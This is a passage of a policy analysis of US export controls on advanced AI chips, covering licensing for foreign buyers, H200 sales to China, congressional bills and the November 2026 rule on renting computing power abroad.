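Under the headquarters test, the dealer needs a licence to sell a server to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, even though it could sell the same server to a German-owned company in Germany without one.

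The Emirati buyer is the hardest case. In July 2026 BIS removed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from D:4 and put it in A:5. Ordinarily that would have ended the licence requirement, but BIS kept it for advanced chips unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who is on it. The November rule's summary contains no change to this arrangement. The dealer can ship without a licence to:

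- an Emirati government agency, though not to a state-owned company or a government contractor;
- either of two approved Emirati AI companies, whose status runs only to April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS renews it;
- one of the listed American AI companies or its subsidiaries.

Any other Emirati buyer needs a licence. BIS has promised to look favourably on applications to supply MGX, an Emirati technology investment company, but the dealer still has to apply. A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, and BIS has 30 days to decide, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

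The server's specifications are the same in all four sales. The Malaysian sale is the only one where whether a licence is needed depends only on location. Most of the dealer's work is therefore finding out who the customer is, which is much harder than checking a chip's speed.

### The worldwide rule that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule would have put nearly every country into a single system. The Biden administration published it as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before leaving office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while making it available to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

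The first of its three tiers consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, which could keep buying chips largely without limits. The third consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, which the US would have continued to deny advanced chips. All other countries were in the second tier, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the Gulf states.

Each second-tier country had a cap on the chips it could import under ordinary licences. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the cap as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A country could double its cap by making certain commitments to the US government. BIS also created an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, for a single recipient.

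The cap was set in TPP, and newer chips have a much higher TPP, so it would have allowed about 50,000 H100s but only 13,000 B300s. Either way, a country could have imported the same amount of peak computing power, but that amount would have become a smaller share of the world's total as other countries moved to newer chips. BIS would have had to raise the cap regularly to keep second-tier countries from falling further behind.

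Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could apply for a status that let them build data centres exempt from the country caps. Companies with this status had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A second-tier government that wanted a very large data centre would therefore often have had to invite an American company to build it.

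The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, the values a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The control covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the developer had released the weights openly.

Nvidia and other chip companies objected that the caps would reduce their sales and push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Allied countries objected to being placed in the second tier. It included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, even though Poland and Portugal are in NATO and goods move freely between EU countries. Capping Poland but not Germany also made little practical sense, since a Polish company could rent the same chips from a data centre in Germany.

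The allies had the better case, because the rule treated close military partners as a risk without any explanation of what they had done wrong. Their objection holds even if the US should limit chip exports to countries that might pass the chips on. The warning about Chinese suppliers depends on how many competitive chips China can spare for export, and Chinese developers were short of chips themselves. But the caps did address a real problem that export licences for China alone could not, which was that a country with cheap energy and a lot of money might build some of the world's largest AI data centres outside US control.

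The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. It promised a replacement but did not issue one. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to. The November rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a licence exception for shipments to companies that manufacture computing hardware.

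### Deals in place of caps

In practice, negotiations with individual governments have replaced the caps. The UAE was first, with a framework agreement in May 2025 that included a 1-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary version would allow the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati AI company G42 and the rest to American companies.

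At 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, a gigawatt would run about 800,000 H100s if none of the power went to cooling. That is sixteen times the basic cap for a second-tier country under the old Diffusion Rule. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because American cloud companies could have built some of this capacity outside the cap, but no second-tier country could have imported nearly as many chips for its own companies.

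Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At 60,000 TPP a chip, each allocation comes to 2.1 billion TPP. Each company could therefore buy more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed its whole country.

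The approved list of July 2026 then freed some Emirati buyers from individual licences. It covers chips in both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the US and its promises to prevent diversion. The Emirati government also reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Morgan Lewis expects the arrangement to be the template for other partners in the Gulf and elsewhere. Saudi buyers have so far depended on individual licences.

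These deals let the US set conditions for a particular company and change them if the company misbehaves, which a cap on a whole country could not do. But they are harder to predict. BIS has not defined what it means for the two Emirati companies to "become U.S. companies", although their approval may depend on it within months. And when investment in the United States is part of a deal, a poorer country has less to offer, even if its safeguards are equally good.

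The American AI Exports Program is the administration's other way of spreading American chips. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the proposals it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order does not specify a volume of chips.

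Selection for the programme doesn't replace a licence, because the packages must still comply with export controls. A group that wants to sell a complete AI system to an Indonesian-owned data centre could have the government's financial backing and still need BIS's permission to ship the chips. BIS added Indonesia to the licence requirement in November 2026, more than a year after the programme began.

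### Permits from other governments

A shipment with a US licence must still comply with the law of any country it passes through. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse the chips. The ministry used the catch-all clause of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which covers goods not on the country's control list.

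Taiwan restricts exports according to who the customer is. In June 2025 its government added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted parties, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them with strategic high-tech goods. This gives Taiwan's courts and customs officers a reason under domestic law to act against a suspicious shipment. A breach of American law alone might not be enough for them to act.

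The Malaysian permit applies to chips leaving or passing through the country, while the new American requirement also applies to chips entering it. If the Malaysian data centre later wants to sell its H100 server to a buyer in Indonesia, it needs both a US re-export licence and a Malaysian permit. Approval from one authority does not bind the other, so the seller should have both decisions before promising a delivery date.

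## Setting the terms for chip sales to China

BIS judges export licence applications under its licence review policy, which for advanced chips going to China was long a presumption of denial. A government can instead allow sales but limit how powerful the chips are or how many can be sold, set conditions on who uses them, or take a share of the money. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the United States tried all of these on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the much faster H200.

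### The H20 and the 15% share

From October 2023, US policy effectively capped the performance of chips sold to China, and Nvidia's H20 fell just below the cap. In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to block H20 sales by requiring a licence for them. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, largely for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant the licences after all.

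As a further condition, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. The government did not publish a regulation for this at the time.

A revenue share is an odd way to address a security risk, because the Chinese customer gets the same chip. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, a payment to the Treasury did not make it safer in August. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, points out that Washington had long refused to treat national security controls as negotiable.

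The charge of 15% of revenue may also be unlawful. Article I of the US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbour. The 15% charge also appears to be based on value. In addition, the law that gives BIS its powers forbids fees for processing licence applications.

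The companies' agreement to pay is a weak defence, because the alternative was losing the Chinese market. The objection may never reach a court, since Nvidia and AMD, which had the best standing to sue, had the least reason to do so.

The arrangement raised very little because Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

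### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for what JD Supra describes as a 25% fee for the US government. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS reviews applications that meet all the conditions case by case and can still refuse them. The rest remain under the presumption of denial.

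The chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X reaches about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits to allow that chip. The chip must also have already been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which should stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

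**Volume.** The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count covers the period from the product's US launch to the date of the application.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers. Their total TPP is 15.8 billion, so Nvidia may export half that to China, or 500,000 H200s. China could then hold up to a third of the H200s in the two countries. If American customers buy another 100,000, the allowance rises by 50,000.

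Khawam puts the actual limit at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which implies that American customers had bought about 1.8 million. He says this limit is roughly twice the number of chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. It equals about 14 billion TPP, eighteen times the basic cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as Poland.

Under the formula, a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would get an allowance of zero, because the cap is half of the chip's American sales. The cap also depends on past sales of old products, not on how much compute either country has. American developers have mostly moved on to faster chips, so China's share of all advanced compute would be much smaller than a third even if it bought its full allowance. But the formula doesn't guarantee this. If American companies went back to buying H200s because newer chips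 were scarce, China's allowance would grow.

**American supply.** The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for American users, which is hard to promise during a shortage. BIS mentions foundry capacity but not memory, which had become the tighter bottleneck by the end of 2025. Each H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and the manufacturer could have put similar memory on a chip for an American customer.

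**Testing.** An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there before export, though it may test only a sample from each batch. It checks the TPP, the memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of the links to other chips. The laboratory may not have a financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. Testing can detect a mislabelled chip but not who will use it a year later.

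BIS relies on promises from exporters and buyers about who will use the chips and for what. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no blacklisted party is involved. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open-weight model that it trained on H200s, because publication transfers the weights to everyone.

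Exporters carry much of the risk because they have to certify facts about companies in China, where they can't easily investigate. According to Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. The most likely buyers also have documented relationships with the Chinese military. The US Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the largest of these buyers, as a Chinese military company, a label Tencent disputes.

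The relaxation covers only end users in China and Macau. A licence application to export H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, even though the company may be able to buy the same chip for a data centre in Shanghai. That seems backwards if the concern is Chinese military access, since American officials can inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China. It makes more sense if the aim is to sell a limited number of chips through one channel that the US can count.

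### The 25% tariff

For the H200, the administration collects money through an import tariff instead of a share of revenue. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, so Nvidia would otherwise have no commercial reason to ship it to China through the United States. But BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the testing has to happen there too. Chips for China therefore have to pass through US customs, where they face a 25% tariff. The tariff applies to semiconductors that meet the same performance thresholds as those in the BIS review policy, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The tariff on a chip with a customs value of $30,000 is $7,500.

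The administration imposed the tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the 15% share, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and courts have usually given presidents broad discretion under section 232.

Khawam notes that critics have nonetheless questioned the tariff's legality. Their best argument is probably that the government taxes these chips because they are leaving the country. An H200 that enters the United States for testing and then goes to China doesn't displace an American product, so it is hard to see what threat importing it poses. A judge who considered the purpose of the whole arrangement and Trump's original announcement might well call the tariff an export tax.

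### What has been licensed and shipped

H200 shipments to China started slowly. On 14 July 2026, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. By mid-August, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

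Washington had licensed far more than that. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each could buy up to 100,000 chips. If all ten bought the maximum, they would get a million chips, slightly more than Khawam's estimate of the volume limit.

The fullest figures are from November, when AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quoted Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive. She said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why it had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent. Around 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong at the time because Beijing had not approved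 large-scale imports.

An H200 costs something like $30,000, so $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 of them. Most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were therefore probably not part of that quarter's sales, unless the 600,000 figure is much too high. The tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would be about $600 million if customs valued them at the sale price.

Nvidia is not allowed to sell its newer chips to China. Its Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B300, exceed the January ceilings, so export licence applications for them still face a presumption of denial.

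### Beijing's limits on buying

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already left American control. Their owners still lack permission from the Chinese government, which has been restricting purchases since the summer of 2025.

Chinese regulators first targeted the H20, calling Nvidia in to answer questions about possible security flaws and telling Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Khawam thinks the likelier motives were to protect Chinese chipmakers and to press for a better chip. That autumn, customs officers reportedly stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports. In November 2025 the government reportedly told data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

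Beijing treated the H200 much the same way at first. Officials called emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders, and in January customs authorities reportedly told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Later the government gave some large companies conditional approval, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. By August it was issuing import licences case by case. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, and Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run that many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

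Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, argued early in 2026 that Beijing's refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese developers badly needed the compute. That was plausible then, since Beijing had just held out against the H20 and been offered the H200. It was harder to believe by November, when 600,000 chips were in storage across the border while Chinese companies ran short. Beijing may still have been hoping for Blackwell, but it had shown that it would accept a shortage to keep its own chipmakers in business.

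### Whether to sell at all

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the rule came out, made the main strategic argument for selling. If Chinese developers build on American chips, the US keeps some leverage over them, and Huawei and Cambricon lose the customers they need in order to improve. Supporters add that revenue from China helps American chipmakers pay for research. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists Trump's own reasons as jobs, manufacturing and benefits for taxpayers.

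Opponents reply that a shortage of chips is holding back China's AI companies. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls it the "central bottleneck". In January, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the lack of compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia profits from supplying them, so both have a commercial interest in the debate.

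Opponents also warn that the Chinese military will use the chips. This is a good reason to refuse particular buyers, but limits on volume do little to prevent military use, because armed forces need far fewer chips than a frontier developer. The argument about the American lead depends more directly on how many chips are sold.

Sacks's argument works only if access to American chips slows China's own industry, and Beijing's behaviour since 2025 suggests that access doesn't have that effect. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January that the purpose of importing chips was to catch up better. When the government tells data centres which chips to install and makes importers buy Chinese chips as well, Huawei keeps its customers whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell. Nvidia still gets revenue from sales, but that has to be weighed against giving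 Chinese developers more of the computing power they say they lack.

McGuire goes further, arguing that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, workable and enforceable while protecting national security, and that the US should ban all such sales. The January rule supports his argument about enforcement, since its most important conditions depend on what happens inside Chinese data centres. His argument is weaker against the limits on performance and volume, which American officials can check before a chip leaves the country.

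### Bills in Congress

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the January rule adopted its core principles, and the rule's certifications about American supply do closely resemble the bill.

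The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further by giving Congress a role in individual licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The administration would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing a chip such as the H200 for China, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. This procedure is modelled on the American law on arms exports. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, none of which ultimately stopped a sale, because Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Most of Congress's influence over arms sales comes earlier, in confidential talks where senior committee members can hold up a deal.

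The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced with four colleagues in April, contained much tougher provisions:

- BIS would have to refuse any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. It would also have to refuse chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 if they exceeded thresholds close to those in 3A090.
- The 30-day review would cover chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more. The H20 would therefore come under review, although 3A090 misses it.
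- All existing licences for covered chips would end, and BIS would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.
- Before each licence, BIS would have to certify that the sale would not harm America's advantage over the buyer's country in installed processing power.

The last of these comes close to a ban. Every H200 that goes to China adds to China's stock and slightly reduces the American advantage, so an official who applied the wording strictly could almost never sign off on a sale.

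Banks got a milder version into the Senate's defence bill in July. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that American supply was safe, that the sale broke no rules on end users, and that unauthorised parties would not get remote access. Exporters already have to certify most of this to BIS under the January rule, so the main change would be requiring officials to certify it themselves. China's government nonetheless denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

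The measures gained support in the autumn. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of another company. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included measures to give Congress power over advanced chip exports. The bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to McGuire, quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A ban starting that month would end around June 2028, about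 seven months before Trump's term ends. The House had not yet voted on the bill when the text was released, so the January rule still set the terms for H200 sales.

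## Working out whether renting out computing power needs a licence

An exporter can lawfully ship chips to a Japanese data centre, which can then rent them to a company in Shanghai without moving them. Until November 2026, US law mostly did not restrict the rental. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting foreign customers use software on American servers was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

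The advice mattered little for AI at first, because BIS did not control AI chips until 2022. Chinese companies later relied on it heavily. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent secured $1.2 billion of contracts for 15,000 more through Datasection, a Japanese provider, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither company could have bought those chips for its own data centres without a licence. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considered cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the chip controls (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

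### Guidance in 2025 and a bill in Congress

BIS first tried to narrow the gap with a policy statement in May 2025, on the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew both that the provider would train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that already had the chips might also need a licence to begin such training, as might any American who helped.

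The licence requirement did not cover ordinary commercial work, so a Chinese company could still rent as many chips as it liked to train a chatbot. A customer with a military purpose would be unlikely to disclose it, so few suppliers would have had the knowledge that triggered the requirement.

Congress has been working on a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access to export-controlled items. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the bill. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the Senate had not voted on its version by that summer, according to Gear Live. The bill had not become law by early December. The annual defence bill, which also covers remote access, could become law first.

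Supporters want the act because BIS's existing powers cover the movement of goods, software and technology, and logging in to a computer doesn't move any of them. BIS made the same argument in its 2009 and 2014 opinions, which makes the objection harder for it to dismiss. In November 2026 BIS avoided the problem by regulating the chips instead of the service. Under its remote access rule, a company needs a licence to ship a chip, or to change what it uses the chip for, if the chip will serve certain customers on a large scale.

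### How the new control works

The control is in § 744.24 of the EAR. A company has to work out which hardware is involved, who will use it, how much they will get and what they will do with it.

According to Morrison Foerster, the covered items include all 3A090.a and 3A090.b processors, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. They also include versions of these products that BIS lists elsewhere because they have encryption features. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is exempt. Nvidia's H20 falls outside 3A090, so a Chinese company can rent any number of H20s abroad without triggering § 744.24.

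Using Huawei's chips to get round the rule is riskier. In May 2025 BIS said that Huawei had probably developed or produced some of its Ascend chips with unlawfully obtained American software or technology. The law firm O'Melveny explains that anyone who uses those chips without a licence could face enforcement action.

The de minimis rule, which normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than about 25% of its value, doesn't apply here. A Malaysian manufacturer can't use the exemption for a server that it knows is going to a data centre covered by § 744.24.

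The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge", when it ships the chips, that they will go into such a data centre. Being aware of a high probability that they will counts as knowledge, as it does under other end-use controls. The same test applies to a company that re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report.

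The control applies to customers that fall under the headquarters test, so an office in Tokyo doesn't exempt a Chinese company. BIS also covers "direct or indirect" access, so a data centre operator can't avoid the control by renting to a local reseller that it knows will pass the capacity on to one of these customers.

The data centre must supply these customers with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of the chips the operator makes available to them. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

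Even above the limit, the operator needs no licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these less of a security threat. ByteDance could presumably use the exemption for TikTok's video feed but not to train a chatbot. Both jobs can run on the same chips, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell which one its customer is running.

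Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese games company. The rented chips have a combined TPP of about 7.9 million, so § 744.24 does not apply. A year later the customer asks for 300 more. That would raise the total to about 12.7 million, and the Japanese company would need a licence before agreeing, even though nobody needed one to ship the chips to Japan.

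BIS can require a licence when the use of chips abroad changes, because that change counts as an in-country transfer even if the chips never leave the building. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including someone who took no part in the original sale.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy for Chinese companies that want to own the chips. An application to put B300s in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. If a Malaysian company owned the data centre and rented the same chips to the same Chinese company, BIS would consider the application on its merits. This makes some sense because an independent owner can cut the customer off, but only if BIS trusts the owner to do so.

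A data centre that was already supplying more than the limit before 19 November has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS doubts it can punish a company for continuing to use chips it obtained lawfully. But BIS can stop the company from getting more chips, which may be just as effective because the industry replaces its hardware every few years.

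The deadline is tight because agencies are supposed to settle an export licence application within 90 days under a 1995 executive order, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get a decision until the last day. Exporters with shipments already on the way had a shorter grace period, until 21 December 2026.

### What a customer can train below the limit

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824 and 758 total 12,000,656. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 94 full servers stay within the limit and 95 exceed it.

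At 16 bits, an H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, somewhat more than the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so 757 chips would deliver:

757 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A customer with 757 H100s is far below the frontier and would need about a century to complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. A run the size of AlphaFold 2's would take about three hours. The same chips could also train a capable language model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s at the bit lengths used for AI. The customer could repeat that run in about five months, and would probably get a better model today because algorithms have improved.

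A customer can also further train an existing model, which usually takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Chinese developers have released many strong models openly. For inference, 757 H100s could run about 23 copies of a model that needs 32 chips, and each copy could serve many people at once.

The limit applies to how much compute a customer has at one time, not how much it uses in total. A company can keep 757 H100s busy for a year, performing about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without a licence. If it rented 1,000 for a weekend, it would exceed the limit while doing far less computing. A limit on total use might better address BIS's concern about training, but the operator would have to meter every customer's use, which is harder than counting chips.

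The same limit allows a rather different amount of training on newer hardware. The figures in the table are based on a job that runs for 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | FLOP at 16 bits | FLOP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 4,320,000 | 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

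The B300's high TPP comes from its 4-bit speed, which doesn't help a developer who trains at 16 or 8 bits. That developer can do about a third less training on B300s than on H100s within the limit. If the developer can make 4-bit training work, the B300s can do about 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, twice what the H100s can do at 8 bits.

At 60,000 TPP each, 200 B300s total 12,000,000 TPP, which equals the limit but does not exceed it. But the 60,000 figure is rounded, so an operator that wants to rent out 200 needs the exact number from Nvidia. The choice is simpler with full racks, because two GB300 racks are within the limit and a third brings the total to almost 13 million TPP, which is over it.

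A single rack of Rubin chips, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, could exceed the limit. Nvidia advertises two 4-bit speeds for the chip, 35,000 trillion operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference. A rack of 72 has a TPP of about 10.1 million at the lower speed and 14.4 million at the higher one. The higher speed depends on compressing data as the chip works. BIS already ignores speeds that depend on skipping zeros, but it is unclear whether it would ignore this one too, so an operator with a single rack and a Chinese customer has good reason to ask BIS.

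The deals that prompted the rule were far above the limit. If each Blackwell chip had a TPP of about 40,000, INF Tech's 2,300 chips came to nearly eight times the limit and Tencent's 15,000 chips to fifty times. BIS has therefore targeted the contracts that matter most for frontier training, while leaving small customers alone.

### Data centres inside the United States

BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", but the explanation of the control that follows covers data centres "wherever located". Read alone, the second phrase would include data centres in the United States.

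Renting out computing power almost certainly does not need a licence. A company needs one only if it exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. If Nvidia has a chip made in Taiwan and sends it to Texas, it does none of these, because the chip is entering the United States. If the Texan operator later rents the chip to a Chinese company, that is not an in-country transfer either, because the term only covers changes within a foreign country. The 2009 and 2014 opinions therefore still protect the rental itself. Wiley also concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position without overturning it.

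The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reads the law the same way. Its article on the rule, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), says that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The headquarters test would not stop them, since it applies to chips going to Chinese companies outside the United States. Laws on foreign investment might, and the May 2025 guidance still applies to Americans who knowingly help train a model for military intelligence.

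A Chinese developer can rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without a licence from BIS, but not in Japan. The US government can send investigators and order the operator to hand over its records more easily in Texas than abroad, but the developer ends up with the same trained model either way. If BIS's main worry is what Chinese companies can train, this difference in treatment is hard to defend. The Remote Access Security Act could help to end it by giving BIS authority over access itself.

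Linked data centres make it harder to tell whether a licence is needed. Suppose an American cloud company rents 500 H100s in Singapore and 500 in Texas to a Chinese customer, and runs the two sites as one. Neither group exceeds the limit alone, but together they do. If BIS counts the chips in Texas towards the total, the company would need a licence to supply the ones in Singapore.

### What companies and officials dispute

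How to count linked sites is likely to be a major subject of the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Cloud companies routinely copy data between buildings and move work to wherever there is room, so a typical group of neighbouring data centres probably counts as linked. It is less clear whether two sites in different countries count as linked if customers can move files between them but have to start each job separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the compute for Chinese customers apart from the rest. This makes counting easier, but operators can't then use those chips for other customers when demand is high.

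An operator also needs to know whether to combine its Chinese customers' rentals when checking them against the limit. BIS's explanation refers to supplying "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in the next. Ten unrelated companies renting 100 H100s each would be far below the limit individually but well above it together. Until BIS clarifies this, the safe course is to count them together.

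Customers can split their contracts too. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers has 3,500, more than four times the limit, although no provider has exceeded it. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across all of them, but they matter much less for running finished models or many small experiments. A provider might never learn about the other four contracts, and BIS would have trouble proving that it knew.

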